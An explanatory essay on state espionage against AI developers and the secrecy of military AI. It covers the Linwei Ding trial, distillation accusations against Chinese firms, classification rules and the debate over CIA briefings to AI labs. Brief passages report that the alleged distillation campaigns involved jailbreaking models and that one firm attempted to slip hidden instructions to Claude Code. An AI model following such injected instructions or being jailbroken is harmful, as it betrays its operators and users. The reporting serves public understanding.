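# State intelligence on AI developers and the secrecy of military AI programmes

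## Who watches whom, and what counts as secret

Governments spy on the companies that build artificial intelligence, and they hide much of what their own soldiers and intelligence officers do with it. They mainly spy on developers of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then write, code and carry out long tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time. Officials call AI "dual-use" because it has both civilian and military uses. The same model can help a student with an essay and help military staff choose targets.

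### The agencies and the developers

In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the agencies that do the watching. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, breaks codes and protects government systems. The Defense Intelligence Agency studies foreign armed forces, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite pictures, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) looks for foreign spies inside the country.

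Civilian offices have also taken on a role in watching AI developers. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends that agencies monitor frontier AI projects abroad. *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists the bodies that are to assess the projects' national security implications: the Energy Department, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

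China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, spies abroad and catches spies at home, work that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has its own intelligence and cyber forces.

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXSI. Among Chinese developers, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, singles out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Z.ai is a spin-off of Tsinghua University, and the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in January 2025.

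### What a state wants, and how it collects it

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model the same day. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open", while others keep them on their own servers and let customers query the model over the internet. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, as Luong notes, while the leading American ones mostly treat weights and training know-how as trade secrets. An American agency can therefore download much of what a Chinese agency would have to steal.

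*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares the theft of training methods with the theft of model weights. Stolen weights give the thief one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Methods matter this much because they reduce the computing power that training requires. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. This is nearly a threefold reduction each year, so a year's worth of stolen methods could make up for a serious shortage of chips.

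This is one reason agencies want to know how much computing power a developer has. The gap was large in 2025. By Luong's figures, training Grok 4, from Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, some 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10^25. An agency would also want to know what a developer's unreleased models can do, what the company plans to build next and which armed forces are buying from it. Staff lists are useful too, because they show whom to approach.

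The oldest way to collect intelligence is to approach a person. An intelligence officer might befriend a researcher at a conference and let the researcher talk, use bribery or blackmail, or get their own candidate hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of getting at a laboratory's methods. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, partly because some of the most valuable ideas in AI are small enough to pass on in a chat at a party. Of the twenty experts, half attended a workshop in May 2025 and half contributed remotely. They judged what an attacker could do and did not count real thefts, so the ranking is informed opinion about feasibility.

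Interception and hacking need no conversation. A hacker who finds an employee's password in an old data breach can log in and copy documents, and an eavesdropper can record a call in which two engineers discuss them. The RAND framework gives a sense of what a state can put into this. Its "standard" operation by a leading cyber power is comparable to 100 people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million, and the strongest states could run more than a hundred of those annually. A top-priority operation is comparable to 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. (These are definitions for planning defences and do not describe particular operations.)

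Satellite imagery of a new data centre shows the cooling equipment on the roof and the power lines running in, which an analyst can use to estimate how many chips the building could power. Open sources are whatever anyone can lawfully obtain, such as technical papers, job advertisements and company accounts. Luong's comparison of Grok 4 with Qwen3-Max used public data.

Finally, a state can ask or order a company to share information. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The American arrangement for frontier models is voluntary. Executive Order 14409 offers developers a scheme that gives the government an "early look" at certain powerful models, and the order creates no compulsory licence, as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed in its summary.

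### Three activities that go by the name of spying

Spying for national security serves the government. An agency might find out whether a foreign model could help hackers break into power stations, so that the government can prepare. In commercial espionage, the agency spies to benefit companies, for example by taking a foreign firm's training method and giving it to a developer at home. Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping foreign spies, as when the FBI warns a laboratory that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers.

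The first two can involve the same stolen document, but American rules separate them by purpose. The White House's *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Executive Order 14086, 2022) governs signals intelligence, which is the interception of communications. One clause, in the copy that Station HYPO (2022) posted, bars agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies "a competitive advantage". Agencies may still collect them to protect the security of the United States or its allies. Under this rule, the NSA could read a Chinese chip designer's plans in order to advise the Pentagon, but not to help an American chip designer.

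In December 2026, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had begun giving top-secret briefings to American AI companies. According to Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, the Post's sources were one current and two former officials, who described the aim as helping the firms keep their lead over China. A new CIA unit tells the firms which American technologies Chinese intelligence is targeting, which is ordinary counterintelligence. It also tells them where China's AI work is advancing or struggling, which looks much more like business advice. The Post itself judged that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against passing foreign trade secrets to private American firms (quoted in Political Wire, *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies*, 2026).

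Whether they do depends on details that the Post did not have. Its reporter could not confirm which companies take part or how specific the material is, and telling a firm that its Chinese rivals are short of chips is quite different from giving it a rival's training recipe. The 2022 clause does not settle the question either. It covers intercepted communications, not reports from human sources, and, as worded, it limits why an agency may collect a secret. It gives less guidance on a secret that an agency collected for good security reasons and that later proves commercially valuable to a company.

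The Chinese government made no such distinctions. According to Stan, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that US intelligence agencies had "mischaracterized competition as a security issue" and stolen other countries' trade secrets. American officials have accused China of much the same thing for years.

### What a government may classify

A government that steals secrets also has to keep its own. In the United States Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have mostly set the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The basic text is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. Under it an official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

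- The official has the authority to classify.
- The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official expects that disclosure would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

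The damage expected from disclosure determines a document's classification level: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, which is an agency's finding that they are eligible, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Someone in government must also decide that the person needs that particular information for a lawful government task, a requirement known as need-to-know. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file, and special access programmes add stricter rules.

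Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company with government customers, told Fortune (2026) that an analyst who works on Iraq should not be reading reports from covert sources on the Chinese military. If every analyst gets an AI assistant that has read all the agency's files, he said, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond sells software in this market, but the problem is real enough, because need-to-know rules depend on each reader seeing only a small part of the files, and an assistant is more useful the more of them it has read.

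The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. But an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds a record when the record's existence is itself classified, so an outsider who receives that answer cannot tell whether a secret programme exists.

These rules suit things the state makes or pays for, such as warships and codes, but they suit frontier AI badly. The first problem is the ownership condition. Under the order, the government cannot classify a training method that a private company's employees invent with investors' money, however much harm its disclosure might do. The government can classify work the same company does to adapt a model under a Pentagon contract, and it can classify the government's own measurements of a commercial product. According to the House Republican Policy Committee,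 Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for testing how good models are at cyberattack and defence, so a model can be on sale to the public while the official findings about those abilities are secret.

AI developers also reveal information when they sell their products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its answers and speed. Outsiders can also train their own model on its outputs, a practice known as distillation.

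American security clearances go almost entirely to citizens, but American laboratories hire from all over the world, including China. According to the RAND report, guarding training methods against a determined state would require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such measures would change a laboratory's daily work and slow its research, and a company might need the government's help with some of them.

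### The kinds of evidence, and how each one leans

Outsiders have to piece the subject together from a few kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it records | Where it leans |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials | Conduct that prosecutors tried to prove in open court | Towards the people who got caught; the ablest spies rarely appear |
| Company logs | Activity on a firm's own systems | Towards what the firm noticed and cared to publish, often about a rival |
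| Leaks | What an insider told a journalist | Towards what someone wanted known, at a moment of their choosing |
| Official orders and statements | Rules and findings that a government made public | Towards what the government chose to release |
| Procurement notices | What an armed force openly asks to buy | Towards unclassified purchases, and towards plans that may never work |
| Satellite images and power use | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity | Towards large sites; the software inside stays invisible |
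| Audits and hearings | What overseers saw and could repeat | Towards the unclassified part of the story |
| Formal models | What follows from a set of assumptions | Towards whatever the modeller assumed |

An accurate leak can still serve the leaker's interests. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report, from current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies. No public budget document would have shown this. The article also described worries in the White House and Congress that a chip shortage was holding the agencies back, which is the argument anyone who wanted the money would make. The figure may well be right, but readers cannot judge how bad the shortage was, because the people describing it may have had a stake in the answer.

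The topics that official statements drop can be revealing. The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment for 2026 gives AI far more room than the previous two and names China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But it has almost nothing on AI in disinformation and election interference, which intelligence chiefs discussed at length at the equivalent hearing in 2024. Between the two, Defense One notes, the Trump administration dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. The threat had not obviously shrunk. The day before the assessment came out, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, warned a conference in Belgium that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

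## Trials, company logs and official advisories: spying on American AI firms

A foreign state or company that wants an American AI developer's knowledge can work through one of the developer's employees, break into its network, or open an account and train a rival model on the answers (distillation). A criminal trial documented one employee's thefts almost hour by hour. Companies and agencies have published accusations of distillation, with a few figures, but hardly anything about hacking.

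### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that lets thousands of AI chips in a data centre run as one machine, which developers need because the largest models do not fit on a single chip. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the servers and the programs that divide work among them.

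According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He was looking for work at the time. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that a recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies by early 2022, with little success. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him the post in June at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800, and he did not tell Google. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu and was running his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models on clusters of chips.

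That November he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. One slide described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. According to a company document he circulated the same month, Zhisuan's people had experience with Google's platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

In early December 2023 Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator called him in China. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing presentation. Staff then went back through the logs and found a year of uploads. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly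 to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives Google too much credit for detecting the theft. The company caught only a small, late batch of files and took Ding's word about the rest. At the trial, its staff blamed the volume of data. Google's logs capture about 3 trillion data points on employee activity every day, and its software records six million uploads and downloads. Ding's way of copying also removed identifying details that the monitoring software relied on.

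That may explain the uploads, but it does not explain why Google missed the conflicting records of where Ding was. While he was in China, Ding had an intern swipe his badge at the office door, but his laptop's network address placed him abroad. Google had an alert for this kind of mismatch, according to the indictment, but nobody at the company noticed the mismatch until the tip came in.

The government's count of what he took grew from more than 500 files in the 2024 indictment to 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, at the trial. It claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, the cards that link machines together, and the software that runs thousands of chips as a supercomputer, but not model weights.

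It is hard to say how much this would have helped a Chinese company. Prosecutors presented no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, or that he had opened them after uploading them. Designs built around Google's chips are also worth less to a company without those chips. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that someone could rebuild the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. The technical department of one prospective employer in China had a similar concern, telling the recruiter that Google's infrastructure was so self-contained that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

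### What the jury found and the judge set aside

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury deliberated for less than three hours before convicting Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

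The two offences differ in who is supposed to gain. For theft of trade secrets, the thief need only intend to benefit someone other than the owner. For economic espionage, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. The foreign government does not have to ask for the theft or know about it. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held this in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024). Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over Ding's case, took the same view in 2025 when he refused to dismiss the charges, Courthouse News Service reported.

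Prosecutors relied on Ding's own plans to argue that he meant to benefit two entities under the Chinese government's control. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China build computing infrastructure at the international level. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank. Prosecutors did not have to show that a Chinese agency had recruited him, and they did not do so. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes the closing argument of his lawyer, Grant Fondo, who answered that "he apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did".

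Ding uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of the government's evidence that he planned to work with state bodies came from the following autumn. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was a "real stretch" to infer that Ding already had that intention when he uploaded the files, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could date the plan to May 2022. They added that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies. Chhabria told them that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

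On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place. There was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

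On 1 September, the court sentenced the former Google engineer to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered about $189,000 in restitution. The amount of the fine is uncertain. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500.

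The acquittal concerns Ding's state of mind on particular dates. It does not rule out that Chinese officials would have welcomed the files, and they might not have needed to ask for them. The FBI has warned that Chinese talent programmes give people a reason to steal, because they reward those who bring foreign technology home. But a reward is much weaker evidence than an instruction, and an applicant may bring only experience. On the evidence at this trial, a frustrated engineer stole documents to start a company and then looked for state customers.

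The US government continued to treat the case as a matter between states. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four Beijing investment entities under a law that allows penalties on foreign parties involved in significant trade secret theft, as IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported. The sanctions did not require a jury verdict. Beijing strongly objected to them, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

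Ding was not a typical spy, because he advertised Google's technology on stage. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that other defendants had behaved in some of the same ways, though "not quite as blatantly". Google caught Ding only because he was so open, which a trained officer's recruit would presumably avoid.

### Break-ins

Officials and former officials say with great confidence that Chinese hackers are targeting AI laboratories, but they have publicly cited very few cases. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, opened his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, with an imagined war over Taiwan in which China's army uses a frontier model "stolen from a compromised American AI lab" to knock American forces offline. He told the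 committee that pieces of every such scenario had already happened. He gave examples of several, such as drones over air bases and a Chinese manufacturer that switched off its equipment abroad by remote control, but named no laboratory that hackers had broken into.

His argument rests on states having resources that no company can match, as the RAND report's definitions of state hacking operations suggest, and on the laboratories holding something those states want. There is also precedent outside AI. According to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), US officials have several times assessed that China stole national security information, notably data on military aircraft.

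All this makes attempts to spy on the laboratories very likely, but gives little indication of how many succeed. Some victims will not know that anyone got in. Others may keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and an intelligence agency that spots an intrusion may stay silent to avoid revealing how it was watching. The list of public cases would probably be short whether or not the laboratories were secure, so outsiders cannot judge their security from it.

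### How answers become training data

Distillation requires no insider or break-in. Suppose a company has a fairly good model, the "student", and wants it to write better computer code. The company sends a large number of programming problems to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. It then discards the bad ones, which is easy with code because a computer can run each program and check whether it works. This leaves a large set of problems with good solutions for the student to learn from.

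The student then trains on the book. It reads a problem and predicts the teacher's solution one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the training program looks at the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher really wrote, and charges a penalty that grows as that probability falls. For a whole answer the penalty is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

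where x is the problem, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the student's probability for it. If the student gave the right token a probability of 0.2, the penalty for that token is 1.61. At 0.8 it is 0.22. The training program makes small changes to the student's weights to bring the total down, and it repeats this across all the examples. Gradually the student comes to write what the teacher would have written, including for many problems that were not in the book.

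The student can be trained without the teacher's weights, because very different sets of weights can produce nearly the same behaviour and training will find one of them. The teacher's developer paid for experts, computing power and many failed experiments before the model could solve such problems. The student's owner can skip that search, because each good answer reflects some of its results. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step working, its "chain of thought", are especially useful, because the student can be trained on the steps as well as the conclusion.

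This method has limits. The student must already be a capable model, so its owner still needs chips, data and engineers. The student learns only what the questions draw out of the teacher, and it picks up the teacher's mistakes too. A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, including skills that nobody asked about.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had run large distillation campaigns against their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Google cited one attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Lawfare, a national security law publication, repeated that figure.

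The US government made the same accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He said they were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and "jailbreaking" the models, or tricking them into breaking their own rules. Kratsios promised to share information with the American companies, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold the foreign firms accountable. Lawfare called the plan underwhelming.

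A much more detailed accusation followed on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) sets out the allegations against each.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
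| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of chains of thought and reinforcement learning data; attempts to slip hidden instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
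| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also disputed the figure that made DeepSeek famous, a training cost of $5.6 million. They wrote that it leaves out what the company spent on data from "malicious distillation". The correction is fair as accounting, but the price of the data probably matters little. At, say, $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $15,000. If distillation helped DeepSeek much, it did so by letting the company skip research, and neither the training cost nor the price of the data measures that benefit.

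### How far the evidence goes

The American developers hold the logs and compete with the companies they accuse, though this does not make the accusations false. A developer can see which accounts belong together, where they connect from and what they ask. Thousands of accounts that send the same kind of coding exercise day and night do not look like ordinary customers. But the logs do not show whether the buyer trained on the answers or how much the training helped. The developer has to infer this from the questions or from the behaviour of the buyer's next model.

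In Ding's case, both sides argued over the evidence in front of a jury. Google's investigator testified, the defence called its own expert, and a judge later decided that the evidence did not support half of the verdict. Advisories are not tested in court. The agencies may have intercepts that would settle the matter, but readers see only the conclusions and have to decide how far to trust them.

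The evidence is again weakest on the Chinese state's involvement. According to CyberInsider, the agencies hold that the Chinese government was likely aware of what the six companies were doing, but that does not show the government ordered it. The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop, which read the advisory as treating the scale of the activity as a sign of Chinese industrial policy. Scale is poor evidence of that, because six competitors short of chips would each have a commercial reason to use distillation without instructions from Beijing.

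It is also unclear whether "theft" is the right word. Distillation is an ordinary technique, which a developer can use to make a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. Trade-secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, as Ding's lawyers repeatedly reminded the jury, but a model's answers go to anyone who pays for them. The stronger complaint is that the companies allegedly got the answers by opening accounts under false pretences and breaking the terms of service.

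The published quantities do not settle how much of China's progress comes from distillation. If Google's 100,000 queries returned 2,000 tokens each, they yielded 200 million tokens. The agencies attribute far more to Z.ai, in the billions of tokens, but developers train large models on trillions, so even ten billion would be a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token training set. A small amount of the right material can still matter a great deal late in training, when developers are training a model that already has broad factual knowledge to work through hard problems. Distillation could therefore plausibly account for a good part of a Chinese model's skill at coding and reasoning. It is much less plausible as an explanation for the whole model, which developers first had to build and train on scarce chips.

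Kratsios argued in April that distilled abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, good blocking should slow the Chinese firms noticeably. If they keep pace anyway, distillation was probably only one of several factors, unless the blocking has failed. Outsiders would again need the companies' logs to tell which explanation is right.

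An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that such beliefs, "whether fully substantiated or not", increasingly lead Washington to see competition with China as a national security matter.

### Should spy-catchers work inside the laboratories?

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee heard former officials argue that American counterintelligence was protecting the wrong targets. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security for George W. Bush, told members that if China's Ministry of State Security was choosing targets today, it would be looking at frontier model companies. H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said the campaign against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place people in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI,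 also wanted tougher action against chip smuggling and said AI could help detect human spying.

Feith's testimony makes the fullest case. During the Cold War, he argued, the most sensitive technology sat in government laboratories and military sites, where counterintelligence officers already worked. Now much of it belongs to companies whose staff travel, publish and change jobs. (He compared the laboratories with the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated even though it was hidden in the desert.) He proposed that agencies identify when a company has become important enough for a foreign service to target, then offer it a named contact, threat intelligence, security assessments and help vetting staff. Firms that receive classified information or sensitive contracts could then face stricter duties. The CIA's reported briefings to AI companies already do some of this. But as Defense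 One noted, the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research.

Much of this is hard to object to. A laboratory that suspects a foreign approach should know whom to call, and Google's handling of Ding suggests that even a rich company with elaborate monitoring can do badly on its own. The objection concerns vetting and who would bear the burden of it.

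The Justice Department has tried a broad campaign before. Under the China Initiative, which began in Trump's first term, it prosecuted a series of American academics of Chinese origin. Most of those cases failed, according to The Wire China. Rights groups criticised the programme, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Ding's prosecution was supposed to be a stronger case because it involved a real theft from an important company. But in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the espionage charges, which he later threw out, had another country been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The prosecutors denied that nationality played a part, and one of them told the jury that it was no crime "to want to help China succeed".

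When spies are rare, even accurate screening also flags mostly innocent people. In an invented example, 1,000 researchers at the laboratories have family in China and two of them are spying. Suppose that a vetting programme catches 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, which would be very good for any test of loyalty. It would flag about 50 innocent people and probably both spies, so about 96 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. Dozens of people may lose access to their own work while they are investigated. Some might leave, and a few might go to China.

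That has happened before. In 2023 one of Ding's colleagues compared their situation with that of Qian Xuesen, an American-trained aerospace engineer who left the United States during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s. Qian later helped China build its first satellite and its intercontinental missiles. Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here."

Feith accepts part of the objection. He wants security to focus on people's access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations, and to protect civil liberties. Ding's case supports him, since nearly everything Google missed was conduct: the uploads, an outside job, and the use of his badge in California while his laptop was in China. A company could check all of these for every employee without asking where anyone was born. Government vetting is harder to keep neutral. If a laboratory required something like an American security clearance,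 which few foreigners can get, for access to its training methods, it would exclude many researchers before anyone had looked at their conduct.

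## Leaks and official assessments: American intelligence on Chinese AI

The public evidence on how American agencies watch China's AI developers consists of one large leak, a yearly public assessment with about a page on AI, and test results for models that anyone can download. No trial or company log documents this monitoring.

The leak appeared in a Washington Post report of 8 December 2026 on the CIA's briefings to American AI companies. The Post had three sources, but not every detail came from all three. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), one former official described the new CIA unit that runs the briefings. A current and a former official named the recipients as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. The current official said Congress knew about the programme. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either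 declined or did not answer. Stan notes that the Post disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI.

The Post could not confirm who takes part or how detailed the briefings are, but the briefings could be valuable even if they include no stolen documents or training recipes. For example, a CIA officer might mention that a Chinese company spent six months on a certain training method and then abandoned it. The American company could then avoid spending six months on the same method.

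Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day, accusing American agencies of theft. She said that China was "gravely concerned" and that countries should develop AI openly and not seek "absolute advantage and technological monopoly", in the wording of Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). She also complained that the agencies confuse competition with security. The complaint is hypocritical coming from Beijing, but some American lawyers and former officials have worried about the line between the two for fifty years.

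### The rule against spying for companies

The United States began with the opposite policy. Early American states, and then the new federal government, paid bounties to people who stole technology from Britain, as David Cohen notes in his Foreign Affairs essay *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026). Cohen was deputy director of the CIA under Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

The modern rule took shape during the Cold War. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to Detroit carmakers, who were losing ground to Japanese rivals. The president's intelligence advisory board rejected the idea as "inappropriate". Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Jimmy Carter, raised it again, but his officers did not see helping business as their job. A later director, Robert Gates, said it was "the role of U.S. business to size up foreign competitors' trade secrets", according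 to the legal scholar Samuel Rascoff. In 1996 a commission on the intelligence agencies strongly endorsed the policy.

In January 2014, seven months after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden began leaking the agency's documents, Obama put the rule into Presidential Policy Directive 28, which barred agencies from collecting trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. The next year he persuaded China, and then the G20 group of large economies, to condemn hacking for that purpose. Stewart Baker (2025) points out in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* that neither has renewed the pledge and that there is no sign that Chinese economic espionage declined.

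Biden repeated the ban in Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. On the same day he revoked most of the 2014 directive, including the section with the ban, so the ban now depends on his order. Donald Trump had not lifted it by late October 2026, according to a Chinese account of Cohen's proposal, 凤凰网's *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026).

The rule is narrower than is often assumed. According to Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, agencies may steal commercial secrets for government policymakers, spy on foreign companies to catch them paying bribes or evading sanctions, and share the results with private firms for any purpose except a competitive advantage. TechSpot notes that the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors during the Cold War. Those contractors were building weapons for the government, whereas OpenAI and Google sell to the public and compete with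 Chinese rivals for the same customers.

The CIA declined to tell the Post how the briefings fit with Biden's order. It could point out that the order covers only intercepted communications, argue that a general assessment of Chinese progress contains no trade secrets, or rely on the order's exception for national security. That exception can now be read very broadly. In July 2026 Jay Clayton, Trump's nominee to lead the intelligence agencies, told senators that "national security and economic security are synonymous", as quoted in Prokerala's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). If officials apply that view to the order, the exception covers almost everything the rule was meant to forbid.

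### The case for helping companies, and the case against

Cohen argues that the ban on spying for companies made sense when government programmes produced most of the technology that mattered for security and the United States led in most of it. Such spying would have distorted the market, and the United States, with the most secrets, had the most to lose if every country did it. He says private companies now make the important advances in AI and chips, while China has caught up or nearly so in many fields. He wants the government to lift the ban formally, spy only on adversaries such as China and Russia, and share the results only with firms in designated frontier technologies, under strict oversight.

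Baker concludes that few other governments have adopted the American ban and that it loses value each year as foreign technology improves. Other governments' practices support his case. Published reports have accused France and Israel of spying on American companies, and a British statute names the country's economic well-being as a legitimate aim of intelligence work.

Neither man has much evidence that stolen secrets would help. Cohen cites a count of 224 Chinese espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. The count shows how often China tried, but not how much its companies gained, let alone what an American laboratory would gain from the secrets of a Chinese one that may be behind it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Business Intelligence And CIA Don't Mix*, from the early 1990s, made the same objection about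 France, whose share of the computer market was small and shrinking despite its alleged spying on American firms.

Baker explains that secrets often disappoint because spies cannot tell which ones matter unless the customer keeps telling them. He recalls hearing that before the first war with Iraq, intelligence officers briefed a general at length on the country's leaders and army, and the general said that all he needed to know was how deep the sand was. A CIA officer who obtains a list of fifty changes that a Chinese company made to its training software will not know which two an American engineer would want. The engineer would have to tell the officer, which would reveal a good deal about the American laboratory's problems. The laboratory would also start to influence what the CIA collects.

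It is then hard to decide which companies should get the help. The officials named five very large ones. A start-up with a better idea but no political connections would presumably have to compete against rivals with access to state intelligence. According to 凤凰网, Peter Chase, a former American diplomat, warned of corruption once a government has something valuable to hand out, and said that choosing the recipients could become a mess. Baker suspects that such corruption occurred in China, where PLA generals found they could sell stolen secrets and let the highest bidder set their hackers' priorities, though he admits he may have the story wrong. He proposes helping only industries that China has targeted, and only companies that accept clearances, security audits and limits on foreign investors.

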